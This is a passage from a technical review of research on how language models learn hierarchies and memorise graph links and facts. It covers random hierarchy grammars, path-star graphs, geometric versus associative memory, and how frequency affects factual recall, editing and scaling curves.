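This is zero whenever $B$ and $F$ have the same length, whatever the model does with them. Real estimates are more complicated because they also account for the spread of the words, but right angles alone are weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. Changing the vectors and measuring the model's answers would test the functional account more directly. The geometry could still be useful to a model even if it comes from word counts.

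### Hierarchies inside a sequence

Words also combine into phrases, and phrases into sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model in 2024 to study how networks learn this nesting. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) describes the model as a simplified grammar with randomly chosen rules. It has $L$ levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens, with $v$ possible symbols at each level. A production rule replaces a symbol with an ordered group of $k$ symbols from the level below. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and no two symbols at the same level can produce the same group.

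In a small example, the symbol $a$ can become 000 or 101, and a higher symbol $\alpha$ can become $aab$ or $aba$. Groups with the same parent, such as 000 and 101, are synonyms. Swapping them changes the visible text but nothing above them in the tree. Synonyms have the same statistical relationship to the rest of the text, so a learner can identify them without seeing the hidden symbols. This extends the earlier idea from single words that can fill the same gap to whole groups of words.

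Suppose a network has to name the top symbol from the visible string. With $v=m=8$, groups of three and four levels, each string has 81 tokens, and every top symbol can produce $8^{40}$ strings, or about $10^{36}$. A deep network needs on the order of $m^L = 8^4 = 4{,}096$ examples, because it can learn that certain groups of tokens are synonyms, replace each group with a shared representation, and repeat this at the next level. Each rule it learns then applies to a huge number of strings. A shallow network can't build up the answer in stages, so the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the string.

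### How much data each level needs

The factor of $m$ per level comes from noise in the correlations. To find out which groups are synonyms, a network has to detect their correlation with its training target. Each unlearned rule between a group and the target weakens this correlation by mixing $m$ equally likely alternatives, so the network needs about $m$ times as many examples to detect it.

When the target is a hidden token instead of the top symbol, the lowest level is the easiest, because a group of tokens and the target can be close together in the tree. Once the network represents the first level, it can use those representations as context for learning the next one. The number of examples needed for level $\ell$ is roughly

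$$P_\ell \approx v\,m^{\ell+2}.$$

In the example above, that is about 4,000 strings for the first level, 33,000 for the second and 262,000 for the third. A network trained on 50,000 strings should learn only two levels, however long it trains. Korchinski and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, neural networks learned the low levels first and higher levels as the amount of data increased.

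Here the smallest units come first, unlike in the four-animal example, because the two hierarchies consist of different things. In a taxonomy, many items share the broad distinction, which makes its mode strong, whereas in a sequence, large units connect distant tokens, which are only weakly correlated. The second case fits the earlier finding that language models learn tokens later if predicting them requires more context.

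A different training target can keep the number of examples needed from growing with the depth of the hierarchy. Korchinski and colleagues grouped tuples of tokens by which symbols occurred in neighbouring tuples, treated each group as a new symbol, and repeated the procedure. Their method then predicts symbols from others at the same level, which are always the same short distance away in the tree. They proved that, under certain conditions on the grammar, about $v\,m^3$ examples suffice for every level below the top, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is about 4,000 strings instead of 262,000.

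In simulations of this procedure, the required data grew as $m^{3.1 \pm 0.3}$, and a neural network trained by gradient descent gave an exponent of about 2.9. The team suggests that a similar difference could help explain why people learn language from so much less text than current models. That is plausible, but they tested it only on artificial grammars.

### From parts to contexts in a transformer

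Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, tested whether a pattern learned by a transformer can become a unit for further learning. They used seven-token strings with five token categories: A, B, M, N and random filler. Some strings contained the pattern BAA together with an M token, and others contained ABA with an N token. Both patterns have two As and one B, so counting how often M and N occur with A and B tokens can't distinguish M from N. Extra strings made M and N statistically independent.

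The transformer learned to fill in hidden tokens. After 4,000 training steps, its first-layer vectors had separated the A and B tokens, but M and N still formed one cluster. M and N separated only after 39,200 steps. The team also made a control language in which they replaced every BAA with ABA, so that M and N had the same context. A second model, trained on this language, never separated M and N, even with 15 times as much training.

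The random hierarchy model predicts this order, parts first and then the contexts of the combined pattern. But the experiment has only one level of nesting, and the transformer might have used something smaller than the full pattern, since two adjacent As occur in BAA but never in ABA. Either way, the transformer learned more than unordered pair counts.

### Where language departs from a clean tree

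The random hierarchy model gives every string the same tree, with groups of equal size, equally likely rules and only one possible parent for each group. In English, by contrast, phrases vary in length, some constructions are far more common than others, and the same words can have two structures. In "I saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" can describe the man or how I saw him. These differences make it hard to apply the sample counts to real text, although the argument about weakening correlations may still hold.

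In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a hierarchical n-gram model of real text that learns its hidden representations from data. Their "tree-gram" multiplies the vectors of neighbouring tokens entry by entry and repeats this on the results, roughly halving the number of vectors at each layer. One setting controls how many tokens the model can use, and another controls the size of its vectors.

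On a 529-million-token sample of TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the best estimates of the achievable loss for sequences of up to about eight tokens. They did better than n-gram count models and, at these lengths, shallow transformers with the same number of parameters. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested. Das and colleagues note that this gap could come partly from how they trained the tree-grams.

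The success at short range is only limited evidence that language has a tree structure. The main tree-grams combine tokens by fixed position, whether or not those tokens form a phrase. When the model could select among trees, it mostly used a few, and removing up to 95 per cent of the trees hardly changed its performance. But the trees it used don't necessarily match grammatical phrases, and the text was children's stories, which are simpler than most writing.

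Some WordNet nouns have several more general terms, so testing the co-occurrence theory required choosing one parent for each. The test also excluded ambiguous words and covered only trees in which every branch splits in two. Only 21 top words had suitable 15-word trees. When branches differ in size or shape, swapping them changes the distances, and the separation into splits becomes approximate. Random variation in the counts can also mix splits of equal strength, so that one component separates both "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree".

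Other properties cut across the tree. Suppose the canary and the salmon are male and the robin and the trout are female, and add "male" and "female" to the table of properties. The canary then has as much in common with the salmon as with the robin. The pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which separates male from female, has strength 1.73, the same as the split between birds and fish, so the two-layer network learns both distinctions at the same time.

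## Memorised links and the global shape of a graph

The canary and the robin share properties, so a few patterns describe most of the animal table. Many other facts follow no such pattern. A model can't predict a country's capital from the capitals of fifty others, so it has to memorise the link between each country and its capital. Yet models trained only on the separate links of an artificial graph often arrange their vectors according to the shape of the whole graph.

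### Two ways to store a link

A model that has to name a neighbour of a given node $u$ assigns a logit $f(u)[v]$ to each node $v$. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of producing these logits.

In an **associative memory**, every node has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a separate matrix stores the links:

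$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)\in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top,$$

where $E$ is the set of links. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every term of the sum vanishes except the one for the link $(u,v)$. The logit is then 1 if that link exists and 0 if it doesn't. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles, so they work nearly as well. The vectors themselves reveal nothing about the graph, and $W$ is the adjacency matrix in different coordinates.

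A **geometric memory** has no separate table:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi_{\text{geom}}(u)\cdot\Phi_{\text{geom}}(v).$$

The vectors factorise the adjacency matrix, much as word2vec's vectors factorise the PMI table. The dot product of two nodes that never occurred together still reflects how far apart they are in the graph. In the original six-node graph, the second eigenvector of the Laplacian can serve as a one-dimensional embedding. With this embedding, *harbour* has a dot product of 0.56 with *salt* (one step away), −0.56 with *pepper* (two steps) and −1 with *oven* (three steps). An associative memory gives *pepper* and *oven* the same logit, 0.

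### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a root from which many separate paths, or arms, of equal length lead outwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it in 2024 as a hard case for next-token prediction. The prompt lists the edges of a new graph and names a leaf, the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the root to that leaf. During training, the model sees the correct path up to each node it has to predict, so once the path has left the root, it can get each node by looking up the neighbour of the previous one. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the later nodes then provide no training signal for planning. At test time, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

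Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had models memorise one fixed graph in their weights, using two kinds of training example. Each edge example had two tokens, a node and one of its neighbours, and together they covered every edge in both directions. Each path example had a leaf, a few "pause" tokens that give the model extra computation, and then the path from the root to that leaf. The team made path examples for 75 per cent of the leaves and tested the model on the rest. For a held-out leaf, the model had seen every edge of the path but never the whole path. The graph's arms share only the root, so the model couldn't assemble the answer from pieces of other paths.

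Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch and report up to 100 per cent accuracy on held-out paths, on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. The graphs had 5,000 arms with a path length of 5, or 10,000 arms with a path length of 6 or 10. Accuracy was lower in some settings but still far above chance, which is one in 10,000 for a graph with 10,000 arms.

Choosing the first node after the root is the only decision on the path, so the team also trained models to predict only that node, with no path examples that showed the later steps. The models still chose the right arm for held-out leaves, again with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Mamba, an architecture that updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention, gave similar results, so the ability doesn't depend on attention.

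Reversed edges were essential on these large graphs. Models that had memorised only edges pointing away from the root struggled to write the path in either direction. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a model trained to recall B from A can't recall A from B. Models that had memorised only edges pointing towards the root could often write the path backwards from the leaf, where each step has one possible answer, but they failed at the forward task. On tiny graphs, a transformer developed a geometry from edges in only one direction, so it is unclear whether models need reversed edges on large graphs to form the geometry or only to use it.

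### Why chained lookups are hard to learn

With an associative memory, a model has to find the first node by looking up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the root. Transformers can represent this chain of lookups, but it is difficult to learn if the loss depends only on the final answer. A chain that is correct until the sixth step predicts no better than a random guess, so gradient descent gets no signal from the steps that were correct. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with their length.

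This argument is informal. Most existing proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which doesn't establish whether one particular graph is. As a more direct test, the team froze the token vectors at their random starting values. The transformer then failed to learn the path-star task in 50,000 passes through the training data. The team calls this preliminary evidence, and freezing the vectors could also have hindered training in other ways.

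In a geometric memory, the same problem can take a single step. If all the nodes on arm $i$ have vectors close to a common vector $z_i$, the model can compare the leaf's vector with those of the root's neighbours and choose the closest match, however long the path is. In the trained transformers and Mamba models, the vectors for the leaf and the first node of an arm were closer to each other than to those of other arms, even for arms that had no path examples.

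The path-star graph is a favourable case, because the whole answer depends on which arm the leaf belongs to. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested a graph in which every node after the root branches in two. The transformer did better than chance there too, but it did much worse when the test leaves came from parts of the graph with no path examples.

### Explanations that fall short

Both kinds of memory can fit the edges, so something must lead training towards the geometric one. The team considered several familiar explanations and found evidence against simple versions of each.

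Path examples might reward the model for learning distances. But the geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges, and in Mamba it was especially clear. When the team later trained such models to find paths, they briefly reached high accuracy on held-out leaves before it fell again. (Further training often damages facts that a model has already stored, so the decline doesn't show that the geometry was missing.)

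A lack of room for a lookup table probably doesn't explain why the models formed a geometry. On tiny graphs, such as a ring of 15 nodes, the team showed that the same architecture could store all the edges associatively if they froze its vectors. When the vectors could change, a geometry formed even in a model with 512 dimensions and no weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The evidence for the large graphs is less direct. An earlier theoretical result implies that a 384-by-384 matrix can hold roughly 147,000 links, which is more than a graph with 50,000 edges needs, even counting both directions. The large models also trained with some weight decay, so those runs don't rule out its influence.

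The geometry is also no easier to find than a lookup table. On the tiny graphs, a wide network with frozen vectors stored the edges in a lookup table in two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about 200 steps to appear. The two results used different learning rates, and the geometry didn't form in this test at the rate that stored the lookup table in two steps. Still, the results don't support the idea that models use a geometry because they find it first.

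For a path-star graph, a geometry does not describe the data more compactly than an associative memory does. An associative memory needs roughly $\log_2|V|$ bits for each edge, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, to record which node is at the other end. For a graph with 10,000 arms and paths of length 10, that is about 17 bits. The most compact geometric scheme that the team describes needs about $\log_2 10{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 44$ bits for each node, ignoring constant factors. These figures can be compared directly because a path-star graph has almost as many edges as nodes. Measured by the size of the weights, the associative and geometric memories are equal or differ by at most a factor of two. This argument applies only to sparse graphs, because a geometry could be much shorter for a graph with many more edges than nodes.

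The results depend on the size of the initial vectors. With the small initial vectors that GPT models typically use, the model trained on the 15-node ring learned a geometry without any added penalty on the weights. With much larger initial vectors and a low learning rate, the model stayed associative, and its vectors remained nearly at right angles to one another. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay restored a geometry. So gradient descent doesn't always favour geometric memory, and any explanation has to account for the starting values.

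### Spectral bias in a two-layer model

To study how a geometry can form, the team removed every layer between the input and output vectors. Each node has a single vector $v_i$, and the model predicts node $j$ after node $i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(v_i\cdot v_j)$. This is a simple version of Node2Vec, a method for embedding graphs. The model has no separate matrix for storing the links, so it can't form an ordinary associative memory.

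After the model trained only on single edges, its vectors aligned with the low eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which vary smoothly over the graph. Researchers call this preference for a few eigenvectors a **spectral bias**. Earlier theories attributed it to a shortage of dimensions, a penalty on the weights, early stopping or training on distant pairs of nodes. This model had 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes, and none of the other conditions applied. This result differs from the theory of word2vec with a squared-error loss, in which a model with enough dimensions eventually learns the weak patterns too.

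The update rule suggests how this can happen. Let $V$ be the matrix with one row per node, $P$ the model's predicted probabilities and $D^{-1}A$ the true ones, where $D$ holds the degrees. A step of gradient descent changes $V$ by

$$\Delta V = \eta\,C\,V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A-P) + (D^{-1}A-P)^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. On a ring of 15 nodes, the eigenvectors are waves, as they were for the months. If the initial vectors are equally long and at right angles, symmetry keeps these eigenvectors fixed, and the part of $V$ along wave $n$ changes at a rate proportional to

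$$c_n = 2\left[\cos\frac{2\pi n}{15} - p_n\right],$$

where $p_n$ is the eigenvalue of $P$ for that wave.

If the initial vectors are long enough, each node at first predicts mainly itself, so every $p_n$ is close to 1. Then $c_1$ is about −0.17 and $c_7$ about −3.96. All the waves shrink, but the fastest shrinks 23 times as quickly as the slowest. As the fast waves disappear, neighbouring vectors become more similar, each node gives more probability to the nodes around it, and the $p_n$ fall. When only the slowest pair of waves remains, the nodes lie on a circle. At a radius of about 2.5, $p_1$ equals $\cos 24° \approx 0.91$, so $c_1$ is zero and the circle stops shrinking. The second wave still has a rate of about −0.06, and the faster waves have more negative rates, so what is left of them keeps shrinking. The result is a two-dimensional circle, however many dimensions the model has. This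 agrees with the experiments, in which rings gave two-dimensional embeddings.

On other graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the eigenvectors stay nearly fixed during training, but they couldn't prove it. They also have no general formula for the final vectors.

The circle fits the data poorly. In this calculation, the prediction for each node puts 40 per cent of the probability on the node itself and only 24 per cent on each neighbour, when the correct figures are 0 and 50. Deeper models can correct the error with directions in which neighbouring nodes have opposite signs. These directions belong to negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, and they lower each node's logit for itself. They also make the embedding look like a zigzag, and neighbours can even have negative dot products, although the vectors still store the graph. Adding an edge from each node to itself removed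 most of the zigzags, because the model no longer had to suppress predictions that a node follows itself.

The vectors of transformers and Mamba models resemble those of the two-layer model but are less tidy. The team conjectures that deep models have the same spectral bias, mixed with some associative memory. But why full transformers would learn a geometry instead of a lookup table is unresolved. The two-layer model can't explain this because it can't form a lookup table in the first place.

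### Facts with several relations

A person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, whereas the links in a path-star graph are all of one kind. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied random facts about $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each. In their construction, a subject's vector contains the vectors of all $R$ answers. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, then selects the answer for the relation in the question. The vectors need

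$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only about doubles their length. This doesn't make the facts free to store. The model still needs a vector for every subject, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions. The storage moves from the MLP to the table of embeddings.

Gradient descent found solutions with this structure in small transformers. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely different set of facts. The MLP retrieved these facts without further training, so it must have learned a general way to select answers rather than a list of facts. This is good evidence that the subject vectors held the facts. But random facts have no large-scale shape, and storing them in the vectors doesn't by itself give a model useful distances between subjects.

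The team also proved limits on answering chains of relations, such as "the mother of the wife of $x$". If a model must answer every chain of $k$ relations without writing down the intermediate steps, it needs either an MLP whose size grows with the number of facts or vectors whose length grows roughly as $R^k$, where $R$ is the number of relations. With two relations and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible chains from each subject. In a path-star graph, each node has only one possible step on the way back from a leaf, so the number of possible paths does not grow with length. Success on ten-step paths in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer ten-step questions over a graph with many relations.

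### A graph that exists only in the prompt

Llama's activations for unrelated words also form a grid when the words in the prompt follow a random walk on a grid. Park and colleagues proved that if a set of vectors minimises the sum of squared distances along a graph's edges, and keeps enough variation in several directions to avoid collapsing to a point, its leading principal components are the low eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the first two components and the predicted eigenvectors was about 0.95 for a grid, between 0.93 and 0.94 for a ring, and only about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

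The team tested whether these components affect the output by replacing a word's first two coordinates with those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent without the change. Replacing three coordinates raised this to 77 per cent. The map therefore influences predictions, but the model also uses information outside the first two coordinates.

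The model might also do well just by copying a neighbour that followed the same word earlier in the prompt. The team calculated how quickly accuracy would rise if the model needed to see a word once or twice before copying. On a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, Llama's accuracy followed neither predicted curve, rising slowly at first and then faster. On hexagonal grids it was generally below both curves, which suggests a different process. These comparisons rule out two simple forms of copying, but a less reliable form could still contribute.

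*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) explains how attention could produce such a map without any change to the weights. It assumes that each word attends to a mix of earlier occurrences of the same word, occurrences of its neighbours on the graph, all words equally, and the first token of the prompt. With a long prompt, each layer partly replaces a word's vector with an average of its neighbours' vectors. This averaging reduces differences between neighbours, so it best preserves patterns that vary smoothly over the graph.

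On a ring of ten words, if half of the attention goes to the same word and half to its neighbours, each layer multiplies the part of the vectors along wave $n$ by

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10}.$$

This factor is 0.90 for the slowest wave and 0.65 for the next, so after ten layers the second wave is about 4 per cent as large, relative to the first, as it was at the start. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the smooth patterns dominate completely as the prompt and the number of layers grow without limit. The proof also allows for other operations between the attention steps, provided they don't strengthen the rough patterns too much.

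The same theory explains a distortion in Llama's grid, whose outer words lie closer together than they should. A random walk visits the inner words more often, so they get more weight in the averages. The eigenvectors of a graph reweighted in this way closely matched Llama's map. The team also predicted that the model would ignore occasional errors in the walk, because these are rough patterns. They made 1 per cent of the steps jump to a random word. With enough context, the model's predictions almost always followed real edges, even though the error rate in the prompt stayed the same.

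The theory's main weakness is that it takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why training produces them. The four types do, however, account for more than 70 per cent of the attention connections the team measured in real models. The proof also doesn't apply directly to graphs stored in the weights, although both cases favour smooth patterns. Averaging across layers removes the rough patterns when the graph is in the prompt, and steps of gradient descent remove them in the two-layer model.

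### Trained structure against prompted structure

Whether a prompt can displace the structure a model learned in training seems to depend on how strong that structure is. For unrelated words, the structure given in the prompt largely replaces the learned one in the later layers. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of Llama, as their meanings suggest, but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring given in the prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that the usual similarity between the words is mostly a rough pattern on the new graph, so repeated averaging removes it.

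The days of the week are harder to rearrange. On a ring that links non-neighbouring days, the calendar order is also a rough pattern, so averaging alone should remove it. But the calendar ring stayed the strongest pattern in Llama's activations, possibly because the theory describes unlimited depth, while Llama has a limited number of layers. The main version of the theory also leaves out residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward and could preserve the calendar order.

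Park and colleagues found that the model's answers shifted to the scrambled order in two stages. Answers in calendar order first dropped sharply, then declined slowly as answers in the new order replaced them. The smoothing along the new edges occurred in the weaker components, which held the new ring.

A structure learned in training may still be more useful for planning than one given in the prompt. In the path-star task, transformers that saw a new graph in each prompt performed at chance, even on small graphs, while models that had memorised a graph could find paths among 10,000 arms. The two tasks differ in more than where the graph is stored, because a memorised graph also stays the same throughout training, which gives its vectors time to settle. But the contrast fits Lepori and colleagues' finding that models struggle to use a grid given in the prompt for anything beyond continuing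 the walk.

### What geometric memory costs

A lookup table with vectors at right angles returns exactly the links it has stored, while a geometry returns an approximation. In the calculation for the 15-node ring, the model assigns about 5 per cent of the probability to each node two steps away, although the training data never pair nodes that far apart. Deep models can still rank the right answers first. Those trained on tiny graphs gave every true neighbour a higher probability than any other node. The approximation errors matter more when a model samples from its probabilities or has to detect that no link exists.

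The distances that show which arm a leaf belongs to can also suggest links that don't exist. A model can infer from closeness that two nodes are probably related, but not whether anyone ever stated a link between them. The two-layer network that attributed some of the canary's yellow to robins made a similar mistake. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric memory could lead language models to invent associations in this way, but they didn't test this.

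Editing a fact shows the difference between the two memories most clearly. To replace the link from $u$ to $v$ with one from $u$ to $w$ in an associative memory, it is enough to add

$$\Phi(u)\,\big[\Phi(w)-\Phi(v)\big]^\top$$

to the matrix. If the vectors are at right angles, no other link changes. In a geometric memory, changing the link means moving at least one vector, which also changes its dot products with other nodes. Two nodes on opposite sides of the ring have a dot product of about −6, so linking them requires a large move that would disturb many correct links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite experiments by Nishi and colleagues in which facts arranged in a cycle were difficult to edit, and they suspect that geometric storage is the reason. How much damage an edit does in a deep model probably depends on how much of the graph it stores in each kind of memory, which researchers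 can't yet measure precisely.

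## Hubs, rare items and learning curves

In the largest path-star graphs, the root has 10,000 neighbours and every other node has one or two. Graphs built from real text are less extreme, but their degrees are also very uneven. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on walks over a scale-free graph with 8,192 nodes and 49,131 edges. In a scale-free graph, most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. Since a walk visits nodes in proportion to their degree, a node of degree 6 appears about once in 16,400 tokens and a node of degree 300 about once in 330.

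The hub's individual links don't appear more often than other links. The walker leaves a node of degree 300 by a particular edge only once in 300 visits, so it crosses every edge equally often, about once per 98,000 tokens in each direction. After 10 million tokens, the smaller node has appeared about 600 times and the hub about 30,000 times, but each link of either node has appeared only about 100 times.

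A learner that estimates the transition probabilities by counting shows what this does to the loss. Let $E$ be the number of edges and $D$ the number of tokens. A node of degree $k$ then appears about $Dk/(2E)$ times. Barkeshli and colleagues derive the average excess loss at such a node, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value. To a good approximation it is

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\cdot\frac{2E}{Dk} = \frac{E}{D}\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

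For 10 million tokens, this is 0.0041 at the node of degree 6 and 0.0049 at the hub. The hub appears 50 times as often but has 50 times as many links to learn, and predictions at the hub are slightly worse. Real text may not balance out this way, because writers may repeat each fact about a famous person more often than each fact about an obscure one. A model could then predict facts about hubs better because their names appear more often, because each of their facts appears more often, or because of their position in the graph.

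### What models know about hubs

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on five knowledge graphs. Three held general facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata (T-REx, WD50K and CoDEx-S). PharmKG8K covered genes, drugs and diseases, and MVPKG covered US politics. The team turned each fact into a sentence and asked each model whether it was true. An entity's score was the share of its facts that the model labeled true.

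Scores generally rose with degree, though much less on T-REx for most of the models. The team attributes this to good coverage of Wikipedia entities in training text, even those with few links. Scores also rose with PageRank, which mostly follows degree in such graphs and so adds little information. Scores rose with Katz centrality on four graphs but followed an upside-down U on WD50K, where the highest groups contained few entities. Betweenness made almost no difference on T-REx and WD50K but a large one on PharmKG8K. Closeness, which is high for nodes with short paths to all others, gave the least consistent results. For GPT-4o, both the most central and the most remote entities scored well on almost every graph.

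The clustering coefficient is more interesting, because it doesn't simply follow degree. In the six-node graph, *salt* has a higher degree than *harbour* but a lower clustering coefficient. Scores rose with clustering for all the models, though hardly at all on T-REx. The team suggests that texts about a close-knit group mention its members again and again. That would again be an effect of frequency, and the study has no counts of how often each entity appears in the training text, so it can't separate frequency from position. (The scoring adds another problem. All the sentences stated facts from the graph, so a model that tends to accept statements about familiar names would appear to know more about hubs.)

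Linked entities had similar scores, and the average gap between an entity and its neighbours was most often around 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the fact that joins two entities counts towards both scores. Sahu and colleagues could still use it to train a network to predict scores from a sample of entities and their neighbours. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on facts about the entities with the lowest predicted scores. These models averaged 69 per cent on the true-or-false task, compared with 62 per cent after fine-tuning on randomly chosen facts.

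A test of position's effect must hold frequency fixed, as the rewired six-node graph and the experiment on movement sequences did. For factual knowledge in language models, researchers could match entities by how often they occur in the training text and then compare their positions. Comparisons between central and peripheral websites need a similar control.

### Counting facts instead of names

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) separates the popularity of an entity from the frequency of a fact. For each question in a trivia collection, the team counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from that year, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55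 per cent when there were around 10,000. These counts only roughly measure how often a fact appears. When the team read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, 60 per cent contained relevant information and only 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question.

People who could see the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, and was poor both times on those that had few.

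The number of documents mentioning the question's entity, or the answer's, also predicted accuracy across the whole collection of questions. But neither count predicted accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that a famous name doesn't help much if the text rarely states the fact in question. The evidence is limited, because accuracy on these questions is low, which leaves less variation to explain. The retraining experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pair either, because deleting a document removes mentions of each entity as well as of the pair.

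Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to perform well on rare facts. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it relies on one family of models and because the same study found that supplying a relevant document with the question reduces the need for repeated exposure in training.

### Frequency and linear maps

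Frequency also affects the form in which a model represents facts. For some relations, a single linear map turns the vector for any subject into the vector for its answer. If $s$ is the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet", then

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

with the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for every musician. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated these maps for 24 relations in two versions of OLMo and in GPT-J, another open model. They obtained $W$ by averaging, over eight examples, how the final vector responds to small changes in the subject's vector. To test a map, they used it to edit a subject's vector so that the model should give a different answer, such as "guitar", and measured how often this worked.

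OLMo's developers published the order of its training data, so the team could count how often each subject and answer had appeared in the same training sequence by any point in training. The success of the edits correlated more strongly with this count (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared. As in the trivia experiment, how often the two names appeared together mattered more than how often either one appeared.

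Edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had each appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps at that point, so the amount of exposure seems to matter more than the stage of training. But Merullo and colleagues didn't vary the frequencies, and common relations such as a country's largest city differ from rare ones in other ways. The thresholds are also based on averages over whole relations, so a particular fact may not fit the map even if its pair appears 1,000 times.

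A model can know facts without representing them in this form. The larger OLMo named the constellations of 84 per cent of stars when the prompt included examples, but the edits worked only 44 per cent of the time. On average, each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times in the training data. The model may store such facts as separate lookups, like the associative memories of the previous section, but the study didn't test this. The reverse also happened earlier in training. At one checkpoint, the edits for foods' countries of origin worked 65 per cent of the time, but the model answered only 42 per cent of those questions correctly.

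The link between frequency and linear maps can help estimate how often terms occur in unknown training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. For 65 per cent of answers, it estimated the term's frequency in the training text to within a factor of ten, compared with 42 per cent for a predictor that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the predictor gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The predictor also did little better than a simple average at estimating how often two terms occurred together.

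### Deleting a fact about a hub

If a model stores a hub's facts close together, removing one of them could damage the others. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, tested this on models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They generated two knowledge graphs, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. One was scale-free, and the other was an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every possible edge is equally likely, so most degrees are close to the average. They gave each entity and relation five names, wrote the facts as three-word sentences and trained small GPT-2 models on a fifth of the possible sentences. The trained models completed about 99 per cent of all the possible sentences correctly.

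To delete a fact, the team used ROME, an editing method that treats a layer of the network as an associative memory. ROME changes the layer's weights in the same way as the edit in the previous section, so that the model answers with a special "deleted" entity. The team then measured how much accuracy fell across all the facts.

On the scale-free graph, the damage correlated strongly with the subject's degree (0.93, 0.99 and 0.75 for models with 6, 12 and 24 layers). On the Erdős–Rényi graph, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.30. The largest fall in accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points, and the average fall was at most 0.09 points on either graph, although the paper's abstract calls the side effects of deleting facts about popular entities "catastrophic".

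The correlation may arise simply because hubs have more facts to lose. If every deletion damaged one in ten of the subject's remaining facts, a subject with 100 facts would lose about ten and a subject with 10 facts would lose about one, even though the hub's facts were no more fragile. Takahashi and colleagues measured the total damage but didn't report how much of it was to the subject's own facts. Hubs also appeared in more training sentences, so this experiment can't separate degree from frequency either. The weak correlations on the Erdős–Rényi graph are partly expected, because its degrees vary less.

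### Learning curves from a heavy tail of skills

As a language model grows or trains on more text, its loss usually falls along a power law,

$$L(D) = L_\infty + B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data can remove. A similar formula, with its own exponent, describes the effect of the number of parameters. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the excess loss. Word frequencies also follow a rough power law with a heavy tail, in which a great many rare words together make up a sizeable share of the text. Many theories therefore trace the learning curve to a heavy tail in the data.

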